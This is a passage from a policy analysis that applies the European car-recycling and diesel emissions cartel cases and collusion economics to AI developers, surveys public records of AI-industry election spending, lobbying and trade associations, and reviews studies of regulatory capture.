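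Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued its own decision on the same day. *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) describes an agreement, from April 2004 to May 2018, not to pay dismantlers or the intermediaries that organise them a fee for each car. About two million cars are scrapped in Britain each year. A hypothetical fee of £10 on half of them would have cost the manufacturers £10 million a year.

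The dismantlers were in a poor position to bargain. Britain has more than 2,000 licensed sites, some run by single-site firms. The manufacturers dealt with them through two intermediaries, with 2022 turnovers of only about £3.1 million and £1.5 million. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* treats the arrangement as a buyers' cartel that left recyclers unable to negotiate a price. The British fines totalled more than £77 million.

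For AI developers that jointly withhold money, the recycling cartel is a closer comparison than the diesel case. Its members withheld payment for work that the law obliged them to arrange, whereas the diesel manufacturers withheld a technical improvement. If a law required AI developers to have their models audited, and they agreed not to pay the auditors, the facts would be very similar.

The comparison is weaker for money owed to a regulator. Dismantlers sell a service, and some manufacturers might have paid them for it without the agreement. Nobody competes over New York's annual charge for large AI developers, so refusing to pay it would break the state's law but might not harm competition in any market. The car makers' offence, by contrast, was the agreement itself and did not depend on their missing a payment fixed by law.

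The recycling case also involved information. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, the manufacturers agreed in 2002 not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required. From 2007 they also agreed not to advertise how much recycled material their new cars contained. Neither promise required anyone to lie, but a manufacturer with unusually recyclable cars gave up the chance to advertise this, which made it harder for buyers to notice that other manufacturers were doing only the minimum. The authority's findings concerned advertising, not information withheld from a regulator.

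### Lobbying through an association

Both authorities also held ACEA, the European car makers' association, responsible. The European Commission fined it €500,000 for organising meetings and contacts between cartel members, as EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* reports. The British decision also covers the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which later gave the authority evidence in return for leniency.

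An association may still lobby for its members. On the day of the diesel decision, the head of the Commission's competition department sent a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) listing other cooperation between the same companies that he saw no reason to investigate further. This included preparing a common position on future emissions laws. He accepted this because it was limited to influencing legislation, but added that it "must not be used to coordinate market conduct". The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal decision.

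Whether coordination is legal depends largely on what the members promise each other. If AI developers agreed on a joint submission against compulsory audits and, at the same meeting, agreed to hire no auditors until the law changed, the submission would not excuse the second agreement, as in American law. Bird & Bird's *EU – How could this happen?*, a law firm's analysis of the recycling case, discusses how hard it can be to tell when talks within an association become illegal.

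The letter also gives some guidance on acceptable technical cooperation. The companies had standardised the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, so that every bottle and pump would fit. They had also set minimum quality requirements for parts, which the department accepted because each company remained free to demand more. They could discuss where drivers would buy AdBlue as long as they shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form.

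AI developers could rely on similar reasoning to adopt a common format for incident reports or a minimum set of safety tests. They would take a much greater risk if they agreed to do no more than the minimum, as the diesel manufacturers did when they signalled that they would not exceed the legal standard.

### Why companies might break a rule together

An example with invented figures shows what companies can gain from coordinating. Each of three companies can save 200 by breaking a rule, and the fine is 900. If only one company breaks the rule, the regulator catches it with probability 0.4, partly because its compliant rivals lose sales to it and have a reason to report it. The expected fine is 0.4 × 900 = 360, which is more than the 200 it would save, so the company complies.

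If all three break the rule, no honest company is left to expose them, and the probability of being caught falls to 0.15. The expected fine for each is 0.15 × 900 = 135. Each company expects to gain 65, so all three break the rule, even though the fine and the saving are the same as before.

The arrangement is also stable once it exists, because a company that went back to complying would give up its expected gain of 65. Starting it is harder, because a company that broke the rule before the others would expect to lose 160. The three companies can solve this problem by meeting and promising to stop complying at the same time. They could also all stop without meeting, if each came to believe that the others had already done so. In that case, a plaintiff in the United States would struggle to show an agreement under *Twombly*.

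A regulator could respond by raising the fine, which would have to be more than 1,333 to deter all three companies at a detection probability of 0.15. Competition law can also deter them. If the companies also faced a one-in-ten chance of an antitrust fine of 1,000, each would expect to lose another 100, and the gain of 65 would become a loss of 35.

Competition authorities often break up cartels by promising immunity to the first member that confesses. This works less well when the cartel's purpose is to break another regulator's rule. A company that confessed would escape the antitrust fine but give that regulator the evidence for its own fine of 900. The company would have reason to confess only if the regulator also offered an amnesty or if discovery seemed likely anyway. Daimler applied for immunity in December 2015, a few months after Volkswagen's emissions scandal broke in the United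 States and nearly two years before the Commission inspected the companies' offices.

### What the diesel agreement cost

In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed this argument into a model and applied it to the diesel cartel. They estimate that the agreement reduced social welfare by between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. Their October 2024 manuscript gives the same estimate and describes the method in full.

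In the model, each company chooses how much to spend on reducing pollution. Its payoff is

profit from sales − (probability of inspection × penalty if inspected).

The penalty includes fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Both the probability and the penalty can depend on what other companies do. A company earns more from sales if it reduces pollution less, because its cars become cheaper to make and have more boot space. It earns less if its rivals do the same, because their cars become more attractive too.

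A company that cuts corners alone therefore earns more from sales than one that does so along with its rivals. If it is unwilling to cut corners alone but agrees to a joint plan, it must expect a lower penalty under the joint plan. The difference must be large enough to make up for the lost sales:

expected penalty alone − expected penalty together ≥ profit alone − profit together.

To use invented figures again, a company might earn an extra 100 from cutting corners alone but only 60 from doing it jointly. If it accepts only the joint plan, it must expect a penalty at least 40 lower than if it acted alone. Nobody can observe the penalties a company expected, but economists can estimate profits from prices and sales and use them to infer this minimum difference.

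In the model, the penalty may be lower for several reasons. A company's reputation may suffer less if its competitors are caught too, and a government may not want to punish an entire industry. Companies that are breaking the rule themselves are less likely to report a rival. A regulator that compares companies may also see nothing unusual if they all perform equally badly.

The economists used data on car sales and prices from 2007 to 2018 in seven countries that make up about 90 per cent of the European market. They added details of tank sizes and boot space, and measurements of exhaust from cars on the road. They estimated how buyers weighed price against features such as boot space and power. Assuming that companies set prices to maximise their own profits, they then worked out what each car cost to make, and found that an extra litre of AdBlue tank cost about €42. Finally, they simulated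 the prices, sales and profits that would have followed if the tanks had been larger.

The road tests showed that diesel cars with AdBlue systems emitted on average three times the legal limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Each extra litre of tank capacity would have cut emissions by about 7.7 milligrams per kilometre. The average tank held 16 litres, and the economists calculated that a car needed a tank of about 30 litres to stay within the limit in ordinary driving.

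They then estimated what the three companies would have done without the agreement, using two scenarios. In the cautious one, the three companies' cars would have used as much AdBlue relative to their fuel consumption as the typical car from other manufacturers. In the other, the whole industry would have met the emissions limit on the road. The agreement reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million in the cautious scenario and at least €345 million in the other.

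| Effect of the agreement, in € billion | If the three had matched other manufacturers | If the whole industry had complied |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of the three companies | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Benefit to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Profits of other manufacturers | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Health damage from nitrogen oxides | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Net effect | −1.57 | −5.57 |

Buyers gained from the agreement, which rarely happens in a price-fixing cartel. Compared with full compliance, they gained about €332 per car with an AdBlue tank, mainly because the cars cost less to make and had more boot space. People who breathed the exhaust lost the most. Buyers' gains are hard to reconcile with the Commission's view, reported in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), that the companies had denied consumers the chance to buy cleaner cars. Alé-Chilet and colleagues found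 no statistically significant evidence that buyers would pay more for a larger AdBlue tank, although few buyers would have known its size.

A similar disagreement could arise over AI. If developers agreed to shorten their safety tests, customers might get new models sooner and at lower prices, while other people bore most of the added risk. Those customers would have little reason to sue, so enforcement would depend mainly on public authorities.

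The economists also looked for evidence of the three reasons for a lower penalty. They simulated a scandal and found it would cost Volkswagen 43 per cent less if BMW and Daimler were caught as well, because buyers could not switch to a German rival with a clean reputation. The saving was 26 per cent for BMW and 22 per cent for Daimler. They also found that a company that broke the limit alone would take 25 to 47 per cent of its extra profit from the other two, giving them a strong reason to report it. Because they had only one cartel to study, they could not tell how much each reason had contributed.

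The lower estimate of the welfare loss is easier to defend. The higher one assumes that every manufacturer would have complied without the cartel, but nearly three-quarters of the tested models exceeded the limit on the road, including cars from companies outside the cartel. Alé-Chilet and colleagues argue that those companies had followed the three German ones. Their estimates of the penalties that outsiders expected imply that everyone would otherwise have complied. The lower estimate of the welfare loss does not depend on those penalty estimates, but it assumes that the outsiders would have kept the same tank sizes without the cartel.

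The study also uses "non-compliance" more broadly than a court would, to mean exceeding the limit on the road. The law at the time relied on a laboratory test, which many of these cars had passed. The Commission said the companies agreed not to do better than the legal standard, but the economists think that in practice they were agreeing to fall short of it.

If this analysis is right, the 21 manufacturers outside the cartel would have earned slightly more without it, but once it existed, they gained up to €327 million between them by following it instead of complying. That would be a warning for regulators, because competition law applied to the three companies that had made the agreement but not to companies that had only copied them.

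Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate the penalty that would have made the agreement unprofitable unless it benefited society as a whole. They conclude that the three companies expected to pay at most 11 per cent of that amount. The companies kept notes of their meetings, which suggests that they did not expect an antitrust investigation at all. The Commission's fines came to about €2.7 billion before reductions. The companies paid €875 million, a little over half of the lower estimate of the welfare loss.

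The economists suggest that fines could rise with the number of companies breaking a rule, and that regulators could reward a company for revealing a joint violation. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act does not rise with the number of companies involved.

### Regulators that compare companies

A regulator that cannot judge one company's performance may learn a lot by comparing several. Alé-Chilet and colleagues cite evidence that US Environmental Protection Agency inspectors pay more attention to companies that seem less compliant than similar ones. They also quote a press report on the diesel cartel, which argued that if one manufacturer had installed larger AdBlue tanks, the authorities would have become suspicious and asked why its cars needed so much more AdBlue than everyone else's.

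Comparing companies can also expose a secret they are trying to keep. Suppose three AI developers know that their models help with 1, 5 and 9 per cent of dangerous requests. A regulator knows the three figures but not which developer each belongs to, and it asks each developer to disclose its own. If none answers, the regulator can only assume the average, 5 per cent, for each. The developer at 1 per cent can improve its position by publishing its result. The regulator then knows that the other two average 7 per cent, so the developer at 5 per cent has a reason to publish as well. Once it does, the regulator knows that the last developer's figure is 9 per cent, even if that developer stays silent.

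An agreement to say nothing prevents this process. The developer with the safest model has the least reason to join, because its silence would make the regulator think its model is less safe than it is. It might still join if it feared that the regulator would set a 1 per cent limit for everyone and that its next model would exceed that limit.

Developers who are legally required to answer a regulator can still agree to answer vaguely. The regulator may take three equally vague reports as the best the industry can do, but one detailed report would show that the other developers could have provided more.

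Economists have studied a similar problem in industries such as energy networks, where each company has a local monopoly. Under yardstick competition, the regulator sets the price each company may charge based on the costs of similar companies. A company that spends 80 per customer when the others spend 100 keeps some or all of the difference. This gives every company a reason to become more efficient and helps the regulator learn what the service needs to cost. The companies can defeat the system by agreeing to keep their costs high.

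In *Collusion under yardstick competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) asked which versions of this system are most vulnerable to such agreements. They hypothesized that companies that deal with a regulator repeatedly are more likely to collude when they would earn little by competing honestly. They illustrated this with an experiment that compared two ways of rewarding participants for their relative performance.

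A company that breaks a collusive agreement risks a return to honest competition. Suppose, with invented figures, that each company earns 50 a year by colluding and could earn 80 for one year by cheating on the others. If each would earn 40 a year under honest competition, a cheat gains 30 at once and then loses 10 a year, so it takes three years to lose what it gained. If each would earn only 5, the cheat loses 45 in the first year of competition, which is more than it gained. Collusion is easier to sustain in the second case because every member has more to lose.

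A regulator that uses comparisons only to impose stricter demands may give companies a stronger reason to collude. In the AI example, the developer at 1 per cent would be less tempted to join an agreement if publishing its result brought it a lasting benefit, such as a quicker review of its next model.

### How far the theory applies to AI developers

Some of the theory's assumptions hold fairly well for AI. Developers know much more about their own models than any regulator, and are few enough to reach an agreement. Their models may also become too important for a government to withdraw all at once. The German car industry had similar importance when it employed about 11 per cent of the country's manufacturing workers.

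The theory applies better to hidden violations than to open refusals. A regulator knows at once if a developer has not paid a fee or answered a letter, so acting together does not reduce the chance of detection. In the example with a saving of 200 and a fine of 900, the companies would gain from an open joint refusal only if they thought the regulator was so timid about punishing them all that the chance of a fine was less than 22 per cent.

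Enforcement also differs. The EU set the limits on car exhaust but left national authorities to enforce them, and Germany had reason to be lenient with its own manufacturers. The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so a developer has less to gain from being important to one member state's economy. In the United States, a state attorney general may be reluctant to act against companies that employ many people there.

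Car makers could buy a rival's car, measure its AdBlue tank and test its exhaust. AI developers can test each other's public models, but they normally cannot see what a rival has told a regulator in private. An honest developer may therefore not know that its rivals are hiding something, which removes one of the main risks of cheating alone. Developers that agreed to withhold information would also struggle to check that the others had kept their word, unless they exchanged copies of their reports, and those copies would be good evidence of an agreement.

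Breaking a rule together may not make detection less likely, since an investigation of any one company could expose the rest. Alé-Chilet and colleagues consider this objection and point to diesel cars. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen in the United States had wanted to know how it managed to sell clean diesel cars when American manufacturers had not. In Europe, almost every manufacturer was selling cars that exceeded the emissions limit on the road, and regulators did not investigate even when outside groups raised doubts.

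## Public records of how AI industry coalitions work

An investigator checking whether AI companies had agreed to break a rule together would probably look first at the places where they already cooperate. AI companies and their investors have political committees, trade associations and a safety forum, all of which leave public records. These records mostly document open campaigning over laws that had not yet passed. They also show frontier developers, or the people who run them, paying for opposite sides of the campaign.

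### Who pays for the election campaigns

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. The main network favoring lighter regulation is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its main committee reported $50.3 million of that to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The largest donors were OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

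Press accounts of Leading the Future name Brockman, not OpenAI, as the donor. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, but other frontier developers have mostly spent elsewhere. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft donate to federal candidates through their own corporate committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Meta announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, which also works on state elections. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of that committee's aims is to counter state regulation of AI.

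Anthropic, by contrast, helps fund the Public First network, which supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network. By September 2026, Public First Action, part of the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

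The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to AI-affiliated super PACs and non-profit groups before the November elections. The donors it names include Anthropic as well as OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The total therefore measures spending on AI politics by a few companies and rich individuals, and overstates their spending against regulation.

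### How the campaigns work

Pooling money lets companies fund campaigns that none of them would profit from funding alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that defeating a bill costs 8 and saves each of four companies 5. A company that paid for the whole campaign would lose 3, but if all four split the cost, each would pay 2 and gain 3. Each company would gain even more if the others paid, which may be one reason some large developers have stayed out of Leading the Future. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects this kind of joint campaigning.

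Political strategists Zac Moffatt, a Republican, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democrats, run Leading the Future. It has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, and two affiliated super PACs, American Mission (for Republicans) and Think Big (for Democrats). Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that several people in the network had worked for the same Republican consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Vlasto also works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the network copied.

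This structure lets the network ask both parties to replace separate state laws with one national set of AI rules. Build American AI also sends candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, and candidates who fill it in know that a group with tens of millions of dollars to spend may read their answers.

The network's advertisements are often about subjects other than AI. One of the first promoted Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, as a Trump conservative and did not mention AI. In New York, Think Big attacked Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Some of its messages dealt with his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left because of the company's immigration work. An early television advertisement criticised his AI bill, but it also claimed that groups funded by the convicted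 fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found that claim inaccurate.

Advertising about immigration can still affect AI policy, because politicians know who paid for it. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator sceptical of cryptocurrency. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, told Bloomberg that members of both parties were scared of a repeat. A legislator who remembers Brown's defeat might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no filing would record that decision.

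Interest groups also spread their message through model bills. A group drafts a law and offers the text to legislators in several states, who can introduce it under their own names. If ten states passed the same text, companies would get fairly uniform rules without needing Congress. Similar wording is a clue that legislators used a model bill, but it can mislead. New York's AI law follows California's because New York's governor insisted on it, and the resemblance alone would not show whether a company had asked her to.

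Groups may also propose exceptions to a bill. In 2024 the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, publicly asked for "discrete open-source exceptions" throughout SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites the request as an example of companies using the language of open-source software to argue for lighter duties.

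### What the disclosure rules leave out

American law requires a good deal of disclosure about political money, but each type of record has its own gaps.

| Record | What the public can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A super PAC's reports to the FEC | Donors, payments, and the candidates it supported or opposed | The original source of money that came through a non-profit |
| A non-profit's advertising about issues | Usually the non-profit's name | Its donors |
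| A quarterly federal lobbying report | The amount, the subjects and bills, and which chambers and agencies lobbyists contacted | Which officials they met and what position they took |
| A comment to a federal agency | The text and usually the author | Drafts and discussions with other companies |
| A trade association's public statement | The association's position | Which members pressed for it and which objected |

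Build American AI can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First's records have a similar gap. It reported no donations for 2025, and one of its affiliated super PACs, Defend Our Values, reported $50,000 from Public First Action. The super PAC's report does not name the people or companies that originally gave the money. State elections, where Meta has concentrated its spending, fall under separate state disclosure rules.

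When a group does not disclose its donors, people speculate about who they are. Transformer found that an officer of Build American AI had been treasurer of a group that funded a campaign against politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency, and that Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly paid for that campaign. Andreessen Horowitz may also fund Build American AI, but shared staff do not prove it, and without a payment record or an admission it remains an allegation.

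The Campaign Legal Center wants rules that make money easier to trace, stronger enforcement of the requirement that super PACs act independently of candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Better disclosure would help investigators identify who funded a campaign, but even a complete list of donors would not show whether the donors had also agreed to withhold something from a regulator.

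### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The companies' filings total $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. This makes Nvidia's spending hard to compare with the others', but it does not obviously explain why the watchdog's total is higher than the total from the filings.

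Spending is rising quickly by either count. The watchdog found that it was 61 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The AI developers still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. That averages about $6.6 million a quarter, three times Anthropic's quarterly record.

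Issue One (2026), which campaigns on money in politics, counted $41.8 million in lobbying by 11 large technology companies and their leading trade associations in the first half of 2026, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Broader counts include many organisations with little interest in frontier models. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all those registered federally, had reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. The research group OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations, including defence contractors and health companies, that lobbied on AI in 2025 (Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*).

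Some of these organisations want stricter rules for AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members stand to lose from AI, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing does not show whether a company supported or opposed each part of a bill, or whether its lobbying worked.

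In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including children's online safety and export controls. OpenAI's interest in antitrust protection suggests it wanted more legal certainty about cooperating with rivals. Such protection could help developers warn each other about an attack, but if Congress drafted it too broadly, it might also protect discussions about what to leave out of a report to a regulator.

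### Trade associations and the Frontier Model Forum

A trade association can ask for policies that companies would rather not request themselves. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants a national AI standard that overrides state laws. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Most of the saving would disappear if state laws had only a slight effect on adoption.

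CCIA also opposes individual state bills. It testified against a broad Connecticut AI bill at a hearing in March 2026, and in May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, arguing that it could create a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Trying to stop a duty from becoming law is ordinary lobbying. CCIA would have been obstructing mandated oversight if it had later organised its members to withhold what the new law required them to provide.

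Other associations include both AI developers and older technology companies. OpenAI and Apple are both partners of the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, Bloomberg Government reported in another analysis. Membership alone is weak evidence of what a company wants. An association may adopt a position that some members dislike, and a developer can support a bill under its own name while its association opposes it.

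The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, works more closely with the technology itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting large numbers of the models' answers. The three companies therefore have a working channel for sensitive information, even though they compete for the same customers.

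Such a channel would make it easier for companies to agree on what to tell a regulator, but they have good reasons to use it for other things. For example, a developer that spots a pattern of suspicious accounts can help its rivals block them without withholding anything from the government. The public records of the forum's work on model copying contain no sign that members have discussed what to leave out of their reports to regulators.

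### What the elections and the fight over state laws show

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the November 2026 elections, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported (85 per cent) won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 per cent) won. Leading the Future had the higher success rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without its support.

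Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. Its Republican affiliate and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates also lost after the affiliate spent more than $500,000 supporting them (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats that year, so these defeats do not prove that the industry's support hurt the candidates.

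The network's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in June. It spent more than $8 million against him, while groups in favour of AI safety spent more than twice as much supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35, with most of the votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* argues that the effect of the AI money is hard to isolate. Lasher was already the favourite, and he was backed by the retiring congressman, the governor and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies interested in the race.

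Both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Brockman also withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cited the New York Times. Influencing a party costs less in primaries because fewer people vote in them, but AI had also become unpopular. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision.

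The industry has had even less success persuading Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump gave the industry part of what it wanted in an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.

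In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from adding new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, a state could still require a report within three. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might continue without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes the original version harder to pass.

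The campaign probably had some effect. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute and advised the FTC under President Biden, thinks the industry clearly lost its fight in Congress over state laws but otherwise had a good quarter, because so little regulation followed. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) relayed her remarks to the Financial Times in July. She thinks the government prefers informal signals to enforceable rules because of lobbying. That is plausible, but the administration also had its own reasons for avoiding strict rules, including competition with China.

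AI developers may ask Congress to override a state law that is already in force, such as California's SB 53, but they must keep sending California the required reports until Congress acts or a court intervenes. If several developers agreed to stop reporting because they expected a federal bill to pass, they would be obstructing oversight rather than lobbying, even if the bill passed a month later.

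### What studies of influence can show

Researchers who study industry influence often ask whether it has led to regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good policy is not capture.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers talk about, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management, usually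 withholding important facts, in 9. The table may have prompted some of these answers, although the researchers also asked for mechanisms it had left out.

Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. One called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments tend to defer to it. Others said large companies may have more control over trade associations than smaller members. A few big developers could therefore make their own preference look like the whole industry's view.

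Their examples of withholding included the limited information OpenAI had published about GPT-4, and one expert mentioned slow or incomplete answers to official inquiries. These complaints predate the current disclosure laws. The study is useful as history and for the methods it identifies, but it cannot show that companies agreed to defy mandated oversight, because no general-purpose AI regulation was being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU at the time.

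Yew and Judge analysed companies' public documents rather than interviews, and argue that safety techniques can also serve to keep regulation away. Developers describe tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies, but too immature to support binding law. OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic used the same idea in 2024 to argue against legislating too prescriptively, too early. Industry-funded research then makes the voluntary approach look more credible. Some of that funding comes through the AI Safety Fund, which receives money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI.

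In another of their examples, Google argued while the EU was drafting the AI Act that technologies to protect privacy should have priority, and that they would make it difficult to give authorities direct access to datasets. Google was free to object to a proposed duty, and its argument could have been correct, since a company cannot easily hand over data that its systems are designed not to collect in one place.

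Yew and Judge explain how the same test can protect the public and help a company avoid regulation. They do not claim that the safety techniques fail or that companies are insincere. Their analysis is weak evidence of coordination, since OpenAI and Anthropic could each have called the science immature simply because it was. Drafts that the companies had shared with each other before sending them to officials would be much stronger evidence.

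In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence and looked for them in 100 news articles published around the negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, most often arguments that regulation stifles innovation and disputes over whether companies had broken existing laws. These counts depend on what journalists chose to cover, and they don't establish coordination, because several companies can make the same argument without having discussed it.

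In the most recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies dominate the evidence that federal agencies receive. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared different types of author, adjusting for comment length.

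A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and those from universities 2.4 times as many. Businesses were also no more likely than others to cite their own work. These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence through public comments. Companies may still do so in private meetings, which the study did not cover. Citation counts also do not show which comments persuaded an agency.

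The result for trade associations is more relevant to coordination. They cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses, and government documents at 2.3 times the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a possible division of labour, in which companies write informally and their associations supply the legal argument. The companies might plan this together, but it could also happen without a plan, because associations employ lawyers to do this work. In either case, the comments are petitions to government, and most concern rules that are not yet binding.

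### Why some developers ask for regulation

Anthropic's support for Public First complicates the usual picture of an industry that opposes oversight. Critics of such support often rely on the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that established companies may welcome strict rules because new competitors find them harder to afford. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $40 million spends half.

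The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about companies' motives. One thought some companies could sincerely want to put public health and safety first. Another said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same cost. A third suggested a company might support regulation to gain a political advantage while its rivals were unpopular. Only three interviews touched on using regulation to affect competition, and one expert thought the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A start-up that can raise $1 billion to train a model can probably also pay for a safety report.

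The details of a law help show which explanation fits. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, so it does little to keep out small start-ups. It could still help a large developer that already publishes safety reports, by making an equally large rival spend money to catch up. A rule that required every company, whatever its size, to hire one of a few expensive auditors would fit Stigler's theory much better.

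A company's executives may also have both motives, believing that advanced AI is dangerous and knowing that the rules they propose would cost their competitors more. Neither motive would make their lobbying unlawful or excuse the company from obeying the law it had asked for. Late or incomplete reports to the regulator would then be better evidence about the company's commitment to oversight than its earlier donations.

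## What AI developers have given regulators and what they have held back

Donations and lobbying filings indicate which laws AI companies want. The fullest record of how the companies behave under existing laws comes from the European Union. A developer may comply with a regulator's request or lawfully refuse it. If it withholds something it may have owed, that is a possible breach. To establish deception, an accuser has to show that somebody knew an answer was false or misleading.

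### The first European requests

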